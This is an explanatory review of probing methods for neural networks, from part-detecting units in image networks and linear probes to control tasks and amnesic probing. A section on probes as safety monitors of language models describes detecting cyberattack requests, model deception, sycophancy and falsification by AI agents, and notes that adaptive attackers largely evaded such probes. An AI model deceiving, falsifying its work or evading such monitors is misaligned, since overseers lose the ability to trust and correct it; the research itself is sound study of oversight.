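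| Cat, eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 (4) |
| Person, foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 (6) |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 (19) |

Without the regressor, the mean AP of the best fifth-layer units falls from 19.0% to 6.1%. The regressor also makes some high scores weak evidence that a unit detects a particular part. One first-layer unit reaches 73.0% for the body of a bottle, although first-layer units respond to something like an edge or a patch of colour in a region 11 pixels wide. The score is probably high because the body fills most of the cut-out picture of a bottle, so a regressor that always produces a large central box will usually be right. The same applies to the torsos of horses, for which first-layer units score zero without the regressor. People's heads are better evidence, because the AP rises from 6.6% in the first layer to 58.2% in the fifth, and adding more units brings no improvement.

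Larger parts generally had higher APs (the correlation between size and AP was 0.7), though this may partly reflect the regressor too. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads were exceptions, as they were fairly small but well detected. To look for an explanation, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out one part at a time in the photographs and measured how much the network's score for the correct object fell. Parts whose removal lowered the score more tended to have higher APs (the correlation was 0.65).

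Choosing units that complement each other raised the mean AP from 19.0% to 24.2%. Taking the same number of units with the highest individual APs gave 18.8%, because these units often detect the same examples of a part and each adds its own false alarms. Using all 256 units gave only 9.2%, because pooling detections adds every false alarm to the list. The linear classifiers of Agrawal and colleagues did best with all the units, since a linear classifier can give an irrelevant unit a weight near zero or use its activity as evidence against the class. The 9.2% is therefore a poor measure of how much information the layer contains.

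### How many parts have a detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if the best group of fifth-layer units had an AP above 30%. By this criterion, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. They call the threshold generous and the number modest, given how much help the units had received. When they instead counted parts for which a group reached a recall above 50%, ignoring false alarms, the number rose to 71. So for at least 37 parts, some group of units responds to most examples but also to too many other things to be a good detector.

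A second experiment started from the units, to count how many respond to any part, including those missing from PASCAL-Part. For each of the 256 units and 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten objects that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. The annotator decided whether at least seven of the ten showed the same thing and, if so, named it. Two experts divided the 4,096 questions, and on a set that both answered, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

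On average, 7% of the units (18 of 256) responded to a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, often a colour, a texture or a piece of a part. Most of the rest had no theme that the annotators could identify. Because the 7% is an average per kind of object, the layer may contain more than 18 units that respond to object parts. A wheel unit, for example, counts for cars but probably not for cows. Zhou and colleagues' workers saw each unit's strongest images from the whole collection, so the share of units they could name isn't comparable with this average.

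Some units responded to different parts in different kinds of object. One responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The annotators could reasonably call it a wheel unit when looking at cars, but a test restricted to cars can't reveal that its precision for wheels would be much lower in a mixed collection.

The annotators judged that 59 of the 105 parts in PASCAL-Part emerged, compared with 34 by AP. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the annotators saw ten strong responses per unit, while AP takes account of every example of the part, every false alarm and the position of the box. The annotators didn't name ten of the 34 parts that passed the AP test. Four of these were animal torsos, for which people preferred narrower names such as "back" or "belly". Another four were views of a vehicle, such as the left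 side of a bus, rather than real parts. The last two were the stern of an aeroplane and the body of a bottle. The annotators also found 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't include, such as the spokes of a bicycle and the neck of a bottle.

Part detectors were much more common among the units that matter most for recognition than among units overall. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues identified the important units by setting one unit's map to zero at a time and measuring how far the network's score for the correct object fell. For each kind of object, only about 9 of the 256 units caused a clear drop. Of these, 40% responded to parts, compared with 7% of all units, and another 18% had no identifiable theme. Switching off the nine or so important units together lowered the average score, initially 69.2, by 48.6 points, while switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8 points. The researchers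 suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how common part detectors are because so many of them are also important for recognition.

### Why scene training gave fewer part detectors

The AlexNet trained on scenes did worse on parts than the one trained on ImageNet's objects. The best groups in its fifth layer had a mean AP of 18.1%, compared with 23.2% for the object network. This at first seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding of more than twice as many object detectors in the scene network as in the object network.

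The two studies counted different things. A scene network can recognise a bedroom from whole objects, such as the bed and the lamp, so telling a cow's muzzle from its ear is less useful to it. An object network has to distinguish many animals and vehicles, and their parts help it do so. The workers' labels had already shown more part units in the object network and more object units in the scene network. The APs also fit this explanation, since the mean rose from 20.0% to 23.2% between the third and fifth layers in the object network but only from 17.5% to 18.1% in the scene network.

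The choice of test images also favoured the object network. PASCAL-Part has cats, cows, cars and aeroplanes but no beds, lamps or buildings, so many of the scene network's object units had nothing to detect. Because the researchers enlarged each object to fill the picture, a unit that had learned to respond to cars at the size they appear in street scenes may have missed the enlarged ones.

### Clusters of joint responses

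Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, hypothesised that object parts correspond to patterns across many units. They used VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, also trained on ImageNet. For many pictures of one kind of vehicle, they recorded the activations of all the units at each position in one layer as a vector and scaled it to length 1. They then grouped similar vectors with a standard clustering algorithm, without using part labels. They called each cluster a "visual concept" and used it as a detector. The closer a new vector is to the cluster's centre, the stronger the detection.

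Wang and colleagues tested the clusters on six kinds of vehicle, first on a few labelled points per object, such as a car's headlights, and then on a denser set of parts that they had people annotate. For each point or part, they compared the best cluster with the best single unit. The clusters had a higher mean AP for all six vehicles, by 0.04 to 0.10 on the points and by 0.08 to 0.17 on the parts. A single unit did better in some cases, such as the nose of an aeroplane, where the best unit had an AP of 0.41 and the best cluster 0.21. Many clusters also responded to two or more parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car, so a cluster isn't necessarily a detector of one named part either.

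The comparison isn't entirely even, since Wang and colleagues fitted the clusters to each kind of vehicle separately, while the units came from a network trained on a thousand categories. For cars, the clusters' advantage also depended on scaling the lists. With scaling, 512 clusters had a mean AP of 0.48 on the labelled points, but without it they had 0.35, below the 0.38 of the best single units. The number of clusters mattered less, and as few as 64 reached 0.40.

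Because of the scaling, a cluster works much like a linear classifier. If p is the scaled list of activations at some position and c is the centre of the cluster, the squared distance between them is

‖p − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2 p·c

Only the last term changes from one position to another. Ranking positions by their closeness to the centre therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p·c, a weighted sum of the units' scaled activations with the numbers in c as weights. Clustering finds these weights without labels for parts such as headlights or wheels. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the same layer using labelled examples of the points. Its mean AP for cars was 0.58, compared with 0.45 for their final set of 176 clusters.

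## Linear classifiers trained on a whole layer

A linear probe is a classifier like the one Wang and colleagues trained on labelled car parts, but it can use everything a layer computes. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because a probe measures the network without changing it.

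### How a linear probe works

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Run labelled images through it and record the activations of one layer for each image as a list of numbers, h.
3. Train a classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict each image's label from h.
4. Measure its error on images that it didn't see during training.
5. Train a new probe on each of the other layers and compare the errors.

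W has one row of weights for each possible label, and b has one constant for each. Wh + b is therefore a list of scores, one per label, and each score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

For example, suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1. The probe's weights for "lamp" are 1 and −0.5 with a constant of −1, and those for "no lamp" are all zero. The scores are 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and 0, which give a lamp a probability of 0.82. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probe's probability for the correct label. For this image, −log p is 0.20 if it shows a lamp and 1.70 if it doesn't.

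Minimising the cross-entropy of a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A difference in probe performance between two layers is therefore unlikely to come from how the probes were initialised. Alain and Bengio advised against probes with several layers partly because training them is not a convex problem.

A probe on a layer with a million activations needs a billion weights, or about 4 gigabytes, to predict ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A probe that large could also memorise its training images, even if their labels were random. Researchers therefore often reduce each feature map to one number or train the probe on a random subset of the activations.

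A probe's error describes the layer as a whole. It doesn't show whether information about the label is in one unit or spread across hundreds, and rotating the layer's axes wouldn't change the lowest error a linear classifier could reach.

### Why accuracy can rise while information falls

Each layer computes its values from the layer below, so it can't contain any information about the image that the layer below lacks. The data processing inequality states this formally. If Y is the label and h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two successive layers, then

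I(Y; h₂) ≤ I(Y; h₁)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Yet probes usually do better on higher layers. Alain and Bengio explain this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can only see the lion in the photograph.

A linear probe can likewise use only information that a weighted sum can extract. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two units, A and B, is on. In the next layer, unit C computes A + B, and unit D computes A + B − 1 with negative values replaced by zero:

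| A, B | Correct answer | C, D | C − 2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | no | 2, 1 | 0 |

A linear classifier on A and B can get at most three of the four cases right. On the next layer, C − 2D gets all four right, even though C and D contain less information about the input, since they no longer show which of the two units was on.

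### What Alain and Bengio found

Alain and Bengio's largest complete set of results is for ResNet-50, a network of 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to the values it receives. They reduced each map to a single number, trained a probe after every block and measured its error on ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

| Position | Numbers given to the probe | Error at the start of the group | Error at the end |
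|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 | – |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The error falls at every step except one, where it rises from 0.76 to 0.77. Part of the overall drop comes from the set-up, because the probe at the input gets only one number per colour and could hardly have done better than 0.99, while later probes get many more numbers. But the error also falls within each group of blocks, where the probes are all the same size. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising, since training only requires a linear classifier to work well on the last layer.

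They found the same gradual improvement in Inception v3, another ImageNet network, after two weeks of training. They gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. This was a quarter of the activations at the smallest positions but about 0.2% of the 426,320 at another, so the errors aren't strictly comparable across positions. Inception v3 also has a side branch with its own classifier, which helps train the lower layers. Probes showed that this branch was slightly ahead of the main one during training.

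In another experiment, Alain and Bengio used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a deliberately impractical one with 128 layers to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set. It wouldn't normally have trained at all, so they added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers. The network then learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half. The overall error didn't reveal this, because the second half could classify the digits alone.

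In their tests on a small convolutional network with random weights, the probe's error on MNIST fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Random combinations of pixels, with negative values set to zero, are easier for a linear classifier to use than the pixels themselves. A low probe error is therefore not enough to show that a network learned to represent something. The probe also has to do better on the trained network than on one with random weights.

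In all these experiments, the probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to output. The results show how the network's answer develops from layer to layer, but not whether a layer represents concepts such as lamps or wheels. Alain and Bengio pointed out, however, that a probe could use any other set of labels.

### Earlier measurements, layer by layer

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, had already compared layers by how well a simple model could solve the task from each. They took 10,000 images and computed how similar each pair was in a given layer:

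k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here x and x′ are the layer's activations for the two images, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The researchers then used kernel principal component analysis to extract the main patterns in this table of similarities, and trained a linear model on the d strongest patterns. The resulting error, e(d), shows how complex a model has to be to solve the task from that layer. This isn't strictly a linear probe, because the similarities aren't linear in the activations.

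On handwritten digits and small greyscale photographs, higher layers gave lower errors with fewer patterns. Montavon and colleagues also trained networks only to tell whether an image was upside down, then tested how well each layer separated the original categories. The layers of a fully connected network did no better than the input, but the first layers of a convolutional network did better, even though it had not been trained on those categories.

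Agrawal and colleagues measured every layer of AlexNet with linear classifiers in 2014. They trained the network on ImageNet and the classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, this time using whole photographs instead of single objects. They also repeated the measurement at different points in the network's training. The values are AP averaged over the classes, in per cent:

| Layer | After 5,000 training steps | After 15,000 | After 305,000 |
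|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 23.0 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| Second convolutional | 33.7 | 40.4 | 45.1 |
| Third convolutional | 34.2 | 46.8 | 50.5 |
| Fourth convolutional | 33.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| Fifth convolutional | 33.0 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| Sixth (fully connected) | 34.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Seventh (fully connected) | 30.9 | 61.3 | 74.3 |

After 5,000 steps, about one pass through ImageNet, the layers above the second were no better than the second. The higher layers became better only later in training, so their advantage doesn't come from the network's layout alone. The first layer hardly changed after 15,000 steps, while the seventh gained another 13 points.

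Agrawal and colleagues also removed some of the information before training the classifiers. When they replaced every positive activation with 1, the seventh layer's score fell only from 74.1 to 73.7, so which units were active gave the classifier almost all the information it needed. Keeping only the largest value of each map raised the third layer's score from 50.7 to 54.1. This was probably because a classifier with 384 inputs instead of about 65,000 overfits less on PASCAL's 5,000 training images, since discarding values can't add information to the layer. Differences of a few points between layers may therefore be due more to the probes than to the information in the layers.

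### Probes for words and sentences

Language researchers developed similar tests at about the same time to find out what information word embeddings contain. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a training algorithm assigns to a word based on the contexts it appears in. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers in seven languages to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech, case and tense from a word's embedding alone.

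Köhn set two reference points for each task. The lower one was the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The upper one was the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent answer, because a word like "put" can be past or present and its embedding can't show which is meant. The better embeddings came close to the upper one. One well-known type reached 94.4% accuracy for part of speech. An earlier study had sorted the same type of embedding into 1,000 clusters and assigned a part of speech to each, which reached 85.8% at best.

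Köhn chose linear classifiers partly because their success implies that each class occupies a single convex region, with no holes or separate pieces. With any linear probe, if a class such as "noun" gets the highest score at two points, it also gets the highest score everywhere on the straight line between them, because every score is linear.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested what information about a sentence is kept when it is encoded as a single vector. They used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. Their classifiers had one hidden layer, so they weren't linear probes.

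One way to make a sentence vector is to average the embeddings of its words. The average doesn't record word order or the number of words, yet the classifiers picked the correct length range out of eight for 45% to 65% of sentences. Always guessing the most common range would have given 20%. The classifiers could predict length mainly from the size of the vector. The numbers in different word embeddings partly cancel out, so the average of many embeddings is usually closer to zero than the average of a few. Adi and colleagues had first suspected that the classifiers were using words typical of long sentences, but accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one.

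A linear probe might have missed the information about sentence length. If sentence vectors point in all directions, the vectors for short sentences form a shell around those for long ones. A linear probe assigns each class a convex region, and any convex region that contains the whole shell also contains the middle. So a linear probe can fail even when the information is present.

Adi and colleagues also tested whether sentence vectors contain word order. They gave classifiers a sentence vector and the embeddings of two words from the sentence, and the classifiers had to pick the word that came first. With averaged vectors, the classifiers were right in 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, mostly because they had learned which words tend to come first in English. Accuracy dropped by only about 3 points when the sentence vector was left out. With vectors from a network that reads a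 sentence word by word, accuracy reached 91% and fell sharply without the sentence vector, so those vectors contained the order. Researchers later developed control tasks to check more systematically how much a probe learns by itself.

Also in 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight trained classifiers on the internal vectors of translation networks. The classifiers predicted grammatical properties of the source sentence, such as whether it was active or passive.

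### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used linear classifiers to find user-chosen concepts in image networks. To define a concept such as "striped", a user collects example pictures, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. In a convolutional layer, the classifier gives every position in every map its own weight, so v can contain thousands of weights.

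The classifiers' accuracy on held-out pictures was high throughout the network for colours, but rose in the higher layers for objects and people.

Kim and colleagues went further and tested whether a concept affects the network's output. Let s(h) be the network's score for "zebra" when the layer's activations are h. The sensitivity of that score to stripes is its rate of change when h moves slightly in the direction v:

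S = lim (s(h + εv) − s(h)) / ε = ∇s(h) · v, as ε → 0

The gradient ∇s(h) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If it is (2, −1, 0.5) for one photograph and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of all zebra photographs for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a score of 1, the maximum.

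A random set of pictures also produces a vector, because a classifier with thousands of weights can nearly always separate a few dozen pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognizing zebras in one layer. However, with 500 repetitions, even an average close to 0.5 could pass the test.

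In two ImageNet networks, the concept "red" was important for classifying images as fire engines, and "stripes" for classifying them as zebras. "Arms" was important for dumbbells, presumably because people in the training photographs were often holding them. The concept "female" scored high for aprons, although neither network had been trained to recognise gender.

The vector represents whatever sets the example pictures apart, which may not be what the user had in mind. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits and ties. Similarly, a vector for "lamp" made from photographs of bedrooms could partly represent bedrooms.

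In the most convincing test, the researchers trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a written caption, which was correct more often for some networks than for others. They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy to find out how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture increased as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Fifty people looked instead at maps of the pixels that mattered most, and they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

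### Probes as monitors of language models

Most new work on linear probes now concerns language models. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has a vector of activations for each token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard linear probe for a text of n tokens with vectors x₁, …, xₙ:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

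where w holds the probe's weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or pass it on for a closer check.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can do this, but running one on every request is expensive. A probe uses activations that the model answering the request already computes, and their best probes performed about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested a combined system that ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive, which was in about 8% of cases. It made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

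The simple linear probe didn't work well enough on long inputs, however, because it averaged the scores of all tokens. Suppose ten tokens reveal an attack and each scores 5, while the rest score 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 50 tokens, but only 0.01 in one of 5,000. The best probes passed the activations through a small non-linear network and then used the highest-scoring stretch of text instead of the overall average. Even these did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to evade them.

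*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a common way to train probes that detect deception. A model is told to be either honest or deceptive, then given the same unfinished true statement, and the probe uses only the activations for that statement. The statement's words are identical in both cases, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The same direction can also be used to steer a model, by adding it to the activations while the model writes. However, the best direction for detecting a behaviour isn't necessarily the best for steering it. For deception, logistic regression (the two-label version of the classifier above) gave the best detector, but the difference between the two groups' average activations steered better. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the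 difference in averages gave the best detector and logistic regression steered better.

Researchers often report the AUROC of such probes, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when the threshold allows few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of what Gemini agents had done, so it detected signs of falsification in the records rather than an intention inside the agents.

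It is also hard to know which property a probe detects. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests. Probes trained on a base model worked about as well on models derived from it, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. Two directions 35° apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82, which helps explain the transfer. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they seem to respond partly to alarming words.

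*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. All are linear, and they differ most in their training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how much that data can matter. Probes trained only on cases where the model answered as it should had an AUROC near zero when the model gave false answers. Guessing would give 0.5, so a value near zero means the probes ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. This is probably because the true answer and the model's answer were always the same in the training data, so the probes learned to predict what the model would say. After training on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases, probes on the final layer reached an AUROC of 1.000.

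## Control experiments on probes, and probes limited to a few units

Even when a probe predicts a label well, two doubts remain. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, using the layer only to tell inputs apart. And even if the layer represents the concept, later layers may not use it. Most experiments on these doubts come from language research, where probes often test for grammatical properties that the network never had to output.

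### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on meaningless labels to see how much a probe can learn by itself. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, a network whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "lamp" was assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "lamp" in the data was labeled a past-tense verb.

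No rule of grammar connects these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. For words missing from the training data, it can only guess. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
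| Linear, using only 10 weighted sums of the activations | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it lets the probe learn most of the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to limit a probe, didn't help. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. It has 45 weights for every number in the vector, and it can reach that score without memorising the whole vocabulary because common words make up much of any text.

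The larger probe also made mistakes of its own. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although its label in the data is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe caused this error by combining two clues, a name and a final "s", that were separate in ELMo's representations.

A harder task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb for a subject. In the control version, each word type attaches at random to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words from products of their activations, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task. The hidden-layer probe's lead of about three points on the real task could come from information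 that ELMo stores in a non-linear form, or from what the probe itself learned.

Selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. On ELMo's second layer, the same kind of linear probe got 96.6% of the real tags right and had a selectivity of 31.4, so its accuracy on the random tags was about 65%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks. So the first layer's small lead on real tags may not come from a better representation of grammar.

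*Probing via Prompting* (2022) has a language model produce the tags itself in response to a learned prompt, without a separate classifier. According to the paper's other tests, this method learns little by itself, yet it got 74.5% of the random tags right on the control task. This challenges the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better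 on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, which mixes in information from neighbouring words without having learned how. A linear probe on its output got 96.3% of the tags right, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, so judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing.

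The selectivities were further apart, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. The probe on the trained layer reached the same accuracy although the words were harder to identify there, so it must have relied more on other information, presumably grammar.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, made a similar comparison for images. They trained one copy of Inception v3 to sort photographs of textures into 47 categories, trained a second on random labels until it had memorised them all, and left a third untrained. Their probes were linear regressions that used an early layer to predict quantities such as the share of orange pixels in an image. The values below are mean squared errors on new data, so lower is better. "Energy" and "correlation" are standard texture statistics.

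| Network | Cyan | Orange | Energy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Random labels | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |

Probes predicted cyan and energy with lower error from the network that had memorised random labels than from the one that had learned real categories. Graziani and colleagues think the memorising network used simple colours and textures to tell the images apart. A successful probe for a colour is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that colour to recognise a category.

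An error of 200,000 for the untrained network means that the regression failed, since always guessing the average share of cyan pixels would give an error of about 1 at most. It doesn't show that the untrained layer had lost the colours. Alain and Bengio's probes worked better on random layers than on raw pixels, so an untrained layer can keep information that a probe can use.

Graziani and colleagues also trained networks with six hidden layers on handwritten digits, with a larger share of wrong labels for each successive network. Probes predicted a digit's area from the first layer equally well in every network, but their predictions from deeper layers got worse as the share of wrong labels rose. A probe for a simple property in an early layer can therefore hardly distinguish a network that has learned its task from one that has memorised the answers.

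### The case for more powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be simple. If the aim is to measure how much information a word's vector R contains about its tag T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag without the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R), because the probe predicts the tag from the vector alone. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vector contains about the tag. The best probe gives the tightest bound, and a weaker one underestimates the information. On this view, the vector containing the information and the probe having learned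 the task are not competing explanations.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task every word has one tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

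The data processing inequality implies that a network's vectors can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. They almost certainly contain just as much, since two different sentences are very unlikely to produce identical vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure how predictable the tags are from the sentence, which is a fact about the language rather than the network.

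Pimentel and colleagues tested their approach on a multilingual version of BERT, a network that learns language by filling in hidden words. For English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for a probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT provided an estimated 0.16 bits more information about the tags. It had an advantage in only five of 11 languages, and in most of the others its estimate was slightly below fastText's. A BERT vector also identifies the word, so perfect probes would have done at least as well on BERT as on fastText in every language. The probes must have had too little data to extract everything.

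This proof is hard to fault, but most people who train probes want to know how easily a network could use the information. Alain and Bengio's lion photograph and its hexadecimal code differ in this respect. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". One rough definition is how well a linear probe can extract the information, which is reasonable because the next layer also starts by computing weighted sums.

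*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe needs a long description to memorise random labels, so a large probe gains little from being able to memorise them, and researchers don't have to tune its size.

### Removing what a probe reads

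Even a highly selective probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by deleting the information a probe reads and measuring how well BERT still predicted words.

They first trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors. They then removed the directions that the classifier used. For one direction w of length 1, the new vector is

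h′ = h − (w·h) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w·h is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). Now w·h′ is zero, as it is for every other word, so this direction no longer distinguishes words. A new classifier may still predict the property from other directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until a new linear classifier did about as well as always guessing the most common label.

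Removing many directions can damage a vector whatever they represent, so the researchers also removed equally many random ones as a control. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right. This is high because it could see the words it had to predict. The other results, with accuracies in per cent, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
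|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The 12 part-of-speech tags provide some of the clearest evidence that BERT uses a property. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, even though the drop was larger, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered accuracy almost as much.

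Probes could also detect where phrases start and end, yet removing this information didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last layer. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did lower its accuracy, but by less than two points.

Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy on a property didn't correlate with the effect of removing it. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can detect information that the network's output doesn't depend on at that layer.

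BERT's predictions depended on part of speech far more for some words than for others. With the words hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

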